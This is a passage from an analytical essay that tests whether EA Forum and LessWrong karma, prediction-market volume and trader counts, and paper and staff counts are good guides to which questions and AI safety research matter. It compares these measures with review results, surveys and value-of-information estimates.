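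The 2022 figures come from an unusual year. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed that November. Many members urgently needed to discuss the collapse, and a commenter who agreed with the team's criticism still thought some of the resulting posts were really valuable.

But a user's analysis of the forum's 2023 data found much the same pattern. Among topics with at least 20 posts, those with the highest average karma included criticism of effective altruist organisations, criticism of the movement's culture, and the FTX collapse. Those with the lowest included decision theory, large language models and effective altruism in Japanese. The last is the clearest case, because if few of the forum's users read Japanese, a Japanese post's low score is almost no evidence about its quality.

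### What karma is for

One commenter replied that karma works well enough for its actual purpose of helping people decide what to read. An ordinary reader can take a high score as a sign that a post is probably interesting and that they will be able to follow it. If long technical treatises filled the top of the list, the score would be less useful to most people, however good they were.

The same commenter argued that karma produces many false negatives but few false positives, meaning that posts with high karma are usually good, while posts with low karma may be bad, too specialised, or just unlucky. If this is right, a high score is a reason for funders to read a post, but a low score isn't a reason to skip one.

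Voters also aren't trying to measure importance. The forum's guidelines suggest upvoting a post if you want others to see it, and few people have the time or expertise to estimate how much good each post will do. One of the two team members accepted much of this and said that a post 1,000 times as useful as another doesn't need 1,000 times the karma, or even any more karma than the other, as long as people see the posts that would be most useful to them.

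One user asked more sharply who the team were to decide which posts are important. Another user pointed out that 80,000 Hours ranked building effective altruism third on its list of the most pressing problems, so posts about the community could be among the most valuable on the site. That user also worried that people would dismiss newcomers' criticisms as bike-shedding.

The team member answered that the problem arises whatever the community's priorities are. For example, a discussion of how to improve the forum's fact-checking is probably more important than one about its font, and most people who care about the forum would agree. But the font discussion is easier to join, so it may get more votes. I find this answer convincing because it requires only that people vote inconsistently with their own standards.

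Another user defended the division of labour, arguing that the forum should concentrate on what its members have in common. Most work on global health, animal welfare and pandemics happens outside effective altruism, so a detailed post about development economics would get better feedback from development economists than from a forum full of students and AI researchers. The user conceded that the argument is weaker for AI safety, because people in the movement do a high proportion of that work.

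These replies defend karma as a reading guide by giving up the idea that it measures importance. They also leave the practical difficulty that votes can't show when a post is extremely valuable because a single decision-maker reads it.

### Tests against later judgments

Nathan Young gives an example of such a post in *Karma Police*. His friend Nuño Sempere published a critical review of the foundation Open Philanthropy's $200 million of spending on criminal justice reform. Young guesses that if Sempere had written it two years earlier, the foundation might have spent $1 million to $30 million less on it. If he is right, that would make the post worth far more than most popular ones.

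To test karma more systematically, Young used the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which users scored old posts from −9 to +9 for how valuable they had been. *Decade review update posts need 1 review to advance* reports that users nominated 592 posts and that a post needed at least one written review to reach the final vote. The forum's team wanted people to reconsider posts from today's perspective instead of relying on their original karma.

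Young took the top 150 posts from the review and looked for them among the top 371 by karma adjusted for the forum's growth. Over half were missing, and he gave each missing post a karma rank of 1,000. The correlation between review rank and karma rank was 0.47.

That figure depends heavily on the made-up rank. If half the posts are missing and the rest are spread evenly from 1 to 371, about 97% of the variation in karma rank comes from the gap between the listed posts and the missing ones. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether posts that did better in the review were more likely to be on the karma list, and shows very little about whether karma put the listed posts in the right order. A different placeholder rank, such as 372, would also have changed the result.

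Young's choice of posts causes two further problems, which push in opposite directions. He included only the review's top 150, and correlations are usually lower within a group of winners than across a full range of good and bad posts. But he also left out posts with high karma that did badly in the review. Fewer than one in five of the 371 posts on the karma list were in the review's top 150. (Some were too new to be eligible, so this isn't a fair success rate.)

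The review is also an imperfect benchmark. Young notes that it missed some of the movement's most influential work, including the books *Doing Good Better* and *The Precipice*, and that it probably undervalued posts that were very useful to a small group.

Vasco Grilo, another frequent contributor to the forum, compared karma with one person's estimates rather than with a vote. Sempere had estimated the research value of the first ten winners of a forum prize in "quality-adjusted research papers", and Grilo had usable figures for eight of them. The correlation with karma was about 0.4, with a p-value of about 0.3. Using the logarithm, square root or square of karma made little difference.

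With eight posts, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to establish even whether the correlation is positive. The comparison is still useful because Sempere's estimates are more independent of the forum's voters than a second vote by the same users would be.

Grilo's model also shows that karma can be a very poor measure of how much more valuable one post is than another. In its best-fitting version, an excellent blog post would get fewer than four points more than a good one, and a particularly valuable paper would get 475. Grilo thought the right figure for the paper was closer to 10,000.

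In a third exercise, the forum invited users to mark the posts from 2023 that they found most valuable. The two leading posts got only 28 marks each. Roughly half of the top ten were about the community or its members' experiences, which suggests that people may value such posts and don't just upvote them because they are easy to judge. But the forum showed each user a list sorted by their own past votes and then by karma, which favored posts that were already popular.

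### The LessWrong Annual Review

LessWrong offers a larger test. Every winter, its users review posts from an earlier year to see which still seem valuable after the initial hype has faded. The review of 2024 posts began on 1 December 2025, and the results came out on 7 February 2026.

*Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced that review, sets out the procedure. A post needs positive votes from at least two people to reach the discussion phase and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Each voter then has 500 points to distribute, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them: 1 point for a vote of 1, 10 for a vote of 4 and 45 for a vote of 9. Someone could therefore give a 9, the top score, to 11 posts or a 4 to 50. Unlike ordinary karma, the limited points make people choose which posts matter most to them.

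By the official count, LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671. Of those, 196 received a written review and a positive vote total, and 50 entered the "Best of LessWrong" collection. A user's count, taken before the review, found 4,244 posts, of which 364 had at least 100 karma. It is unclear why the totals differ, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

If all 50 winners had at least 100 karma, then 13.7% of the 364 posts with that much karma won. The true figure is probably lower, because posts with less karma can win. At least one winner, the essay *Thresholding*, had not built up a score on the site before it was nominated, because a reader cross-posted it specifically to nominate it.

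LessWrong's collection describes the winners without their original karma, so the number that started below 100 is uncertain. The conclusion doesn't depend much on it:

| Winners with under 100 karma | Success rate with 100 or more | Success rate with under 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 0.26% |
| 25 | 6.9% | 0.64% |

The last row is close to the maximum, because about 25 winners were among the 100 posts with the most karma. Even then, a post with at least 100 karma was about 11 times as likely to win as a post with less. Someone who read only posts with at least 100 karma could skip 91% of the year's posts and still find at least half the winners, possibly nearly all.

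Karma works less well for choosing among the posts that pass this filter. The next table compares the winners with rankings on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The top 50 rankings are from June 2026 and the next 50 are from April 2025, so the cutoff between them is slightly inexact.

| Rank by karma | Winners | Share of posts that won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 11 to 25 | 8 | 53% |
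| 26 to 50 | 8 | 32% |
| 51 to 100 | about 6 | about 12% |
| 101 to 364 | at most 25 | at most 9% |

The top 50 posts by karma included 19 of the 50 winners, while a random 50 of the 364 would have included about seven. Karma therefore gives some indication of which posts win, even among those above the threshold. But someone who read only the top 50 would have missed the other 31 winners, and within the top 50 a higher rank didn't reliably improve a post's chances.

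None of the four posts with the most karma won. The first was a fundraiser for the site, the second announced an album of songs, and the third reproduced emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. People had good reasons to upvote all three, but supporting a fundraiser is different from judging an essay to be a lasting contribution. One user who bet on the review's results in prediction markets made the same point about an announcement of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death, which many people presumably upvoted to express condolences.

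Several features of the review make karma look better than it would against an independent benchmark. Posts with at least 100 karma are the default candidates, so a neglected post is considered only if someone remembers it. Lower-karma posts do get nominated, since even if users had nominated all 364 high-karma posts, about 300 of the 671 nominations would have gone to others. But a post still can't reach the final vote unless someone who has seen it writes a review.

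The voters overlap as well. Only 363 people voted in the review, and LessWrong multiplied their votes by their strong-vote power, so the people who had the most influence on the original scores also had the most influence on the later ones. LessWrong introduced this weighting a year earlier in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, which calls karma "a pretty messy indicator" and says the team didn't want to give high-karma users too much power. Most long-term users still had eight or nine times the basic weight.

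Winning the review could also raise a post's karma afterwards, which would make the June 2026 ranking look better than the original one. The three posts that appear in both rankings show no sign of a large effect, though three are too few to settle the matter. Two winners, *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow* and *Believing In*, gained 30 and 28 points between the two dates, while *My Clients, The Liars*, which didn't win, gained 37.

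The review is poor at identifying popular posts that turned out to be wrong. A commenter on the announcement suggested an "anti-review" to find posts that many people loved but that proved false or badly confused. Another replied that comparing the karma list with the review results already does this. That only partly works, because the comparison would also pick out the fundraiser and the album, which nobody thinks were false. Users who think a post is bad may also stay silent, because under the rules even a critical review can help it qualify for the final vote.

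The review also measures a broader kind of value than a funder of AI safety needs. Roughly half the winners are about AI, and the others include essays on sports gambling, artificial sweeteners, American shipping law and catching dysentery in a medical trial. An excellent essay on shipping law deserves to win, but its win doesn't help a funder judge which AI risks are most dangerous.

### The same post on two forums

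Authors often publish the same article on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, so comparing its two scores can show how much a score depends on the audience. In 2025, a forum user sorted 189 such articles into six categories and estimated how much LessWrong karma each category earned per point of EA Forum karma.

| Subject | Articles | LessWrong points per EA Forum point |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
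| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | 1.50 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 0.97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | 0.80 |
| Doing the most good | 24 | 0.42 |
| Other causes | 11 | 0.34 |

These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose an article on a hypothetical AI risk gets 60 points on the EA Forum and a factual article about AI gets 100. The model predicts that the first will get 90 points on LessWrong and the second 80. Each article's value to the world is the same on both forums, so at least one of the two rankings must be incorrect as a measure of value.

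The ratios are less certain than they look in the table. The user reported no margins of error and assigned the categories by judgment. The method also gives popular articles more influence, since one with 200 points on the EA Forum counts 16 times as much as one with 50. Authors choose which articles to cross-post, so the ratios may not hold for articles that weren't cross-posted. The model accounted for about 59% of the variation in LessWrong karma, but its fit was forced through zero, which makes that percentage hard to compare with one from a regression without that constraint.

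A funder who relied on LessWrong votes would rank speculative work on AI higher, relative to factual work, than one who relied on EA Forum votes. Looking at both would help to identify posts that appeal mainly to one audience. It wouldn't correct errors that the two communities share, and many people use both sites.

### Topics and members' priorities

People sometimes judge what a community thinks is important by counting what it posts about. On the EA Forum, even the choice of count matters. The table shows where six topics ranked in 2023, according to the same user's analysis that found high karma for criticism:

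| Topic | Rank by posts | Rank by comments | Rank by total karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Community | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Building effective altruism | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cause prioritization | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Existential risk | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Global health and development | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Global health ranked below AI safety on every count, yet members consider the two about equally important. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that in the 2024 survey of roughly 1,850 people in the movement, around 70% rated each cause as a top or near-top priority. When respondents had to choose a single top cause, 31% chose AI risks and 29% chose global health and poverty.

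AI can take up even more of the front page than it does of these rankings. A new user who had expected a mixture of causes counted at least six threads about AI among the 11 displayed. By comparison, survey respondents wanted, on average, 35% of the movement's resources to go to all causes focused on the long-term future, including AI, 36.6% to people alive now or in the near future, and 24.3% to animals.

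One front page is a tiny sample, and posts can have several topic labels, so the difference between six elevenths (about 55%) and 35% is weak evidence. The rankings for the whole of 2023 are better evidence that global health gets less discussion than members' priorities suggest.

Part of the explanation may be who posts. Highly engaged respondents gave more weight to AI and animals than others did, and wanted 38.9% of resources to go to long-term causes and 29.6% to people in the near term. If a few very active users write much of a forum's material, it will probably reflect their views more than those of the wider membership. AI also produces constant news, and one forum user suggested that it is more fun than global poverty to argue about online.

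The survey can't show whether the forum discusses AI too much. Members' priorities are opinions, and many members formed them partly by reading the forum. A cause's share of discussion also doesn't have to match its share of money. A charity that distributes mosquito nets may need millions of dollars and very little debate, whereas an unsolved question about AI may need a lot of debate before anyone knows how to spend money on it.

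## Prediction-market participation as a measure of a question's importance

People trade on prediction markets for many reasons, and most of these have little to do with how much the answer matters. Traders' interest might still be a better guide to importance than karma is, because a trader, unlike a forum voter, can lose money.

### Price, traders and volume

The number of traders in a prediction market and its volume (the money traded) both measure attention. Neither they nor the price shows how much harm the event would do. For example, a contract on an earthquake and one on a football match can both trade at 10 cents and have 500 traders.

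The number of traders and the amount they trade can diverge. On Polymarket, one of the most popular prediction markets, people bet every month on which company will have the top-ranked AI model. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, lists 439 traders, 4,152 transactions and $109,000 of volume for the January 2026 contract on Elon Musk's company xAI. That averages about $250 per trader, but one person may have traded $50,000 while hundreds of others traded $20 each.

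Long shots can attract a lot of the money. People traded $29.0 million on that January question, and Accrue, another site that lists these markets, shows $7.5 million of it on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that did not win. In March, Accrue showed $3.1 million on Baidu, which traders gave a 0.1% chance. Some traders may have been betting against these companies for a tiny, nearly certain profit, and others may have been making very small bets on an unlikely but large payout. Neither motive has much to do with how important Meituan's AI research is.

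Volume also depends on how a site counts it. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens, so 1,000 contracts at 0.1 cents each cost $1. Struct lists several trades like this for the French company Mistral. A site that counts contracts at face value would record $1,000 of volume for each of these trades.

### What draws traders

Most traders on prediction markets are there to gamble. An analysis by the head of an AI forecasting company (Asterisk, 2026) found that sports made up roughly 90% of the volume on Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival. On Polymarket, sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80%. Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, add that most customers don't look for the best price, which someone trading purely for profit would do.

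Traders also need questions that will have a clear answer, preferably soon. The monthly AI question suits them well because a public leaderboard settles it at noon on the last day of the month, with alphabetical order as the final tiebreaker between companies. A question like "Will AI companies hide evidence of dangerous behaviour?" may matter far more, but traders could still disagree about the answer ten years later.

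A distant deadline also reduces the annual return on the money traders tie up. Suppose a contract on an event before 2036 trades at 15 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is 10%. Betting against the event costs 85 cents and pays 90 cents on average, a profit of 5.9%. Over ten years, that is less than 0.6% a year, so the trader would do better with a savings account. Some platforms pay interest on deposits or lend traders money to reduce this problem. Without these measures, a question about the 2030s can have few traders and a badly wrong price, even if many people care about it.

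How much people trade on a question also depends on how much they disagree about it. If everyone thinks a disaster has a 30% chance of happening, nobody expects to profit from trading a $1 contract on it at 30 cents, however terrible the disaster would be. A trivial question that divides people can attract heavy trading.

Finally, a sponsor can pay for participation by funding an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell, which gives well-informed people someone to win money from. The number of traders then partly reflects the sponsor's budget. Creating a market isn't enough to attract traders, since many of the markets created automatically for the LessWrong Review drew none.

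### Why extinction contracts don't work

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if humans go extinct by 2050 costs 5 cents. Someone who believes the chance is 20% should normally buy it, but they would lose 5 cents if humans survive and could not collect the dollar if humans go extinct. They would do better to sell the contract and spend the 5 cents now. Sceptics will also want to sell, so the price should fall towards zero whatever anybody believes.

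Financial theory gives the same result. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use the standard formula for the price of an asset:

price = E[M × payout]

E is the average over possible futures, and M is how much investors value an extra dollar in each future relative to a dollar today. M is zero in futures where everyone is dead. An extinction contract pays out only in those futures, so its price is also zero.

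On Manifold, where users bet play money, a few wealthy users have held markets on human extinction at the price they consider right, even though they are bound to lose by doing so. That price is more like a statement of their opinion than a market forecast.

A private deal can get around the problem if the sceptic pays first. For example, a sceptic could give a worried person $100 now, and the worried person could promise to repay $200 in 2040 if humanity still exists. This requires a lot of trust, and the size of the bet depends on how much the worried person could repay.

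### What interest rates can show about AI

Borrowing money works much like that private deal, and people do it on an enormous scale. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

If people expect to be dead soon, they have little reason to save. If they expect to be fabulously rich, they also have little reason to save. In both cases there is less money to lend, so interest rates should rise. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

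r = ρ + σg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the rate of economic growth. The discount ρ covers impatience and the risk of death, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the interest rate would be 31%. A 5% annual risk of extinction would instead raise ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about 5 percentage points.

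Actual rates were far lower. The 30-year US rate was 1.6% after inflation at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was not close or investors were badly underestimating it. If investors were underestimating it, philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

This inference uses only a price, the interest rate, and no measure of attention such as how many people trade bonds or how often they talk about AI.

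One reply is that investors who foresee transformative AI have no good way to profit from it. A bet on higher interest rates pays off only if other people notice the danger (or the coming riches) while money is still useful. A few investors also can't move world interest rates by spending their own savings, because that would take tens of millions of people. A commenter on an appendix by Chow and colleagues similarly observed that no financial analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. These objections are strongest for sudden extinction. If AI sped up growth gradually, investors would have years to spend their winnings, so low rates are stronger evidence against gradual growth than against sudden extinction.

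Later evidence complicates the argument. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors saw the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger. The falls came mainly around releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their predictions for general AI.

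In a simple version of the standard model, the average fall would mean that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. But Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect faster growth. For instance, the gains from AI might go to rich people who save most of their income, which would push rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* likewise argues that falling yields need not be bad news for AI's effect on growth. The pattern may also depend on the kind of release, since a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

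Investors therefore seem to react to AI news, but it is hard to tell what they now expect, so the low rates of 2022 are weaker evidence about AI than they first appeared.

### Which AI questions people trade on

Traders bet large sums on the monthly question about the best AI model. The table shows its trading volume in six of the past twelve months, from DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

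| Month | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $36.3 million | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | $3.2 million |
| April 2026 | $21.1 million | $1.4 million |
| June 2026 | $22.3 million | $56,000 |
| August 2026 | $3.3 million | $155,000 |
| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

Trading volume on Polymarket from August 2025 to October 2026 was about $202 million, compared with $12 million on Kalshi. The Kalshi figures count every contract at $1, so the gap in real money may be larger. Polymarket's volume fell by 91% between December and August, but the importance of the race between AI companies is unlikely to have fallen that much.

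The question itself isn't very informative because it depends on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. Asterisk reports that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure. In October, Google won on Polymarket, but every contract on Kalshi lost because traders there bet on named models and none of the listed models came first.

Even the best-model question accounted for only about one dollar in every 68,000 traded on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's total volume that quarter was about $142 billion.

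Questions about regulation appear to get much less money than questions about which company is ahead. In mid-June 2026, Struct listed these volumes for individual Polymarket contracts:

| Contract | Volume |
|---|---|
| Nvidia is the world's largest company on 30 June | $3.33 million |
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI sells shares to the public by 30 June | $687,000 |
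| A moratorium on AI data centres passes before 2027 | $132,000 |

The Anthropic contract had 15 times the volume of the moratorium contract. By early November, people had traded about $319,000 on another Polymarket contract, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* But one contract is weak evidence about trading on regulation in general, and the moratorium contract had a later deadline than the other three. The comparison also doesn't cover trading on AI accidents or safety research.

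The best comparison for those subjects comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The team collected 265 questions about AI's medium- and long-term future, almost all from Manifold and Metaculus. (Metaculus users forecast without betting money.) About 48% of the topic labels they gave these questions concerned AI's capabilities and investment in it, while only 12% concerned alignment and 7% concerned harms. In the team's interviews about the best warning signs of extinction from AI, the shares were 36%, 20% and 20%, respectively.

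These percentages are shares of questions, not of participants, but Manifold questions needed at least 50 traders to qualify. Among the questions that McCaslin and colleagues chose for their popularity, a Manifold question about AI-made films had 1,023 traders, and a Metaculus question about copying a human brain into a computer had 424 forecasters. Those counts date from 2023, and participation on both sites may be quite different now.

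### Artificial trading

Some volume doesn't represent anyone's interest in the question. In wash trading, people buy and sell the same contracts among themselves so that a market looks busier than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Columbia University looked for clusters of Polymarket accounts that traded almost entirely with one another, and estimated that wash trading averaged 25% of trading on the site over three years. The estimated share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell sharply in the spring, and was back at about 20% in early October 2025.

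The researchers did not suggest that Polymarket itself was responsible. Fortune (2024), reporting on an earlier analysis by the firm Chaos Labs, describes a likely motive. Cryptocurrency platforms often reward active users with free tokens, and there were reports that Polymarket might launch its own.

Artificial volume can change the ranking of markets only if its share differs between them. Suppose one market has $10 million of volume, 60% of it artificial, and another has $6 million, 10% of it artificial. The first has $4 million of real trading and the second has $5.4 million, so ranking them by total volume puts them in the wrong order.

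Counting traders instead of dollars only partly helps, because one person can open many accounts. Chaos Labs estimated that wash trading probably accounted for about a third of the users and about a third of the volume in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market.

### Whether busier markets are more accurate

Participation could also be useful if busier markets had more accurate prices. Asterisk tested this on Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, roughly a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume tended to be more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy.

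Some of this may be because entertaining questions attract many people who know little about them. A large volume can also come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each, so counting people might give a better result than counting money. A Metaculus employee compared 64 questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold and found that Metaculus had more forecasters on average and smaller errors. But the two sites also combine forecasts differently, so the extra forecasters may not be the reason for the smaller errors.

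Even an accurate market forecast wouldn't make a question important. Traders may know almost exactly how likely a sports team is to win its next game, but that probability doesn't help a funder of AI safety set priorities.

### Value of information

A funder could instead estimate a question's value of information, which is how much they expect learning the answer to change their beliefs or improve their decisions.

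Suppose a funder thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, and can learn the answer to one of two questions.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 30% | 11% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 5% | 9% |

Both sets of numbers are consistent with the starting belief. For A, 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and for B, 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 9 = 10. A yes to question A would move the funder's belief by 20 points and a no would move it by 5, so the expected shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. Either answer to question B would move it by 1 point.

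Question A is therefore eight times as informative as B by this measure. But B may well attract more traders, particularly if it concerns a famous company and ends next month. The funder couldn't tell from the number of traders that B's answer hardly matters.

McCaslin and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, use a slightly different measure, the share of a person's uncertainty about the final outcome that a question is expected to remove. They quantify uncertainty as entropy, the standard measure in information theory. On that scale, A would remove 13.6% of the funder's uncertainty and B 0.17%. The ratio between them grows from 8 to about 80 because this measure gives much more weight to large changes of belief.

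To find informative questions, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting). Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change that estimate. This produced a "conditional tree", a diagram in which each branch shows how the chance changes if an event does or doesn't happen. The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

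Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of the interview questions, and seven or eight of them rated ten popular questions from Manifold and Metaculus. These are some of the average scores:

| Question | Origin | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people voting, travelling or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
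| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| AI makes purchases autonomously | Interviews | 0.02% |
| AI-made films | Platforms | 0.00% |

Among questions ending by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The films question had 1,023 traders, and its score rounded to 0.00.

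This is the most direct evidence that heavily traded AI questions can be nearly useless for judging the largest risk. But the study was small, so a single enthusiastic rater could raise a question's average a lot. The raters were sceptics, who put the chance of extinction at about 0.25% on average. The study's group of worried experts put it at about 17%, but they did not rate most of the popular questions.

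The study also doesn't show that popularity and informativeness are unrelated. McCaslin and colleagues compared popular questions with questions that experts had designed to be informative, so it is unsurprising that the expert questions did better. They left out platform questions that asked directly about extinction and limited the number by famous authors. Testing participation itself would require rating popular and unpopular questions from the same platform. The number of traders would be a misleading statistic if the unpopular questions did better, but a harmless one if they did equally badly.

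Questions can also be important for reasons other than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that popular questions are often important in themselves, whether or not they help predict something else. A question about AI and unemployment could get a very low score here and still matter to millions of people.

A change of belief does not always improve a decision. If a funder would support the same project whether the chance of catastrophe was 5% or 30%, a question whose answer moves their estimate from one to the other has no practical value to them. The best questions for choosing grants are those whose answers would change which projects the funder supports.

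### When a stake means something

The best argument for using participation to measure a question's importance is that traders commit money. A person who puts $1,000 into a contract for a year gives up the interest and may lose the whole sum, while an upvote takes a second. Someone willing to make that trade probably thinks they know something about the outcome or cares about it.

Some traders use prediction markets to insure against events that would hurt them. A shipping company that would lose $5 million if a war closed a strait could buy contracts that pay out if the strait closes. The more it stands to lose, the more it should want to buy. If most trading were of this kind, volume would reflect the size of the harm, at least to people who could afford to insure themselves.

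Risks do seem to be able to draw traders. Asterisk counted 2,821 markets that help to monitor risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures. Their median volume was $82,000, compared with medians of roughly $13,000 to $44,000 for three other kinds of market it considered potentially useful. But wars and other geopolitical events made up the largest share, and a story usually has to be big news before it attracts enough traders. When Kalshi launched weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations in 2021, they averaged only $8,000 each. Kalshi was new and small then, so the low average reflects the platform's early stage more than a lack of public concern.

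Insurance also fails for the worst AI risks. Nobody can insure against extinction, and someone who fears that a small group will use AI to seize power may doubt that that group would honour the contract.

A funder can still learn something from participation by comparing contracts that are otherwise alike. Suppose two contracts on the same platform end on the same day, settle on official figures and receive no subsidy. One, about AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, has 900 traders, and the other, about such attacks on water companies, has 60. The difference is some evidence that more people feel exposed to the first risk or think they know something about it, though a week of headlines about hospitals could produce the same numbers.

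## Papers, citations and staff as measures of which safety research matters

Researchers usually commit more to a topic than traders do to a contract. A doctoral student may spend four years on one question, and employing ten people to study it costs a company millions of dollars a year. Counts of papers and staff could therefore be a better guide to which research is worth funding than votes or trades are, provided researchers choose topics for the good the work would do.

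Checking whether papers, citations and staff show which safety research matters requires a ranking of research directions that isn't based on those measures. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical research. The Delphi ranking can't be used for this because it covers risks, and a severe risk may have no promising line of research.

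### How specialists rated the research

Between December 2024 and March 2025, respondents picked the broad categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems, and applying the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage).
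- Tractability: an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. The table shows the top five areas and two much lower ones, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
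| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons abilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models scheme, deceive or persuade people, and understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
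| 76 | Optimization and loss landscapes | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Research on how several AI systems interact also ranked high, while mathematical theories of why deep learning works ranked last.

O'Brien and colleagues also count eight areas as important but not tractable on this budget, although their table lists nine. Most concern security engineering, such as protecting model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft. Controlling access to models ranks 44th because it scored only 2.75 for tractability, although only two areas scored higher than its 4.75 for importance. A government with $500 million to spend could reasonably rank it near the top.

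The promise score is closer to marginal value than anything the Delphi panel estimated, because the tractability question is about additional money, but it doesn't measure how much harm a grant would prevent. Respondents could strongly agree that a solution would "significantly" reduce the risk whether they expected a reduction of 5% or 50%, so an area with a small chance of an enormous benefit may score below one with a reliable, modest benefit.

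### What three or four raters can show

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers that the team used as examples of each area. About one in ten took part, and each area got an average of 5.2 assessments.

Three people rated the top area's importance, and all gave it the maximum score of 5. If one had answered 2 instead, the area's promise score would have been 17.0 and it would have dropped from first place to about 14th. Detecting hidden capabilities had the most raters, with 16, and scored 18.6. Even so, its 95% interval runs from roughly 17.0 to 20.2, which includes the scores of at least ten other areas.

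The survey can support broader comparisons, such as between evaluating dangerous abilities, which scored around 20, and deep-learning theory, which scored between about 5 and 9. The few people who rated deep-learning theory had chosen that category as one they knew, so hostility from outsiders doesn't explain the low scores. In general, though, different people rated different areas, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work.

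A further 29 areas have no ranking because two or fewer people rated them, so a funder shouldn't read their missing scores as low ones. The unranked areas include every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. One unranked area is research on preventing AI from concentrating power, although the Delphi panel ranked power centralization fourth among the 24 risks.

### Where the papers are

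The broadest recent count of safety papers covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The next table compares the topics of those papers with the promise scores. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

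| Area | Promise | Raters per question | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for weapons and hacking abilities | 19.1 to 20.2 | 3 to 4 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 19.7 | 9 | 2.3% |
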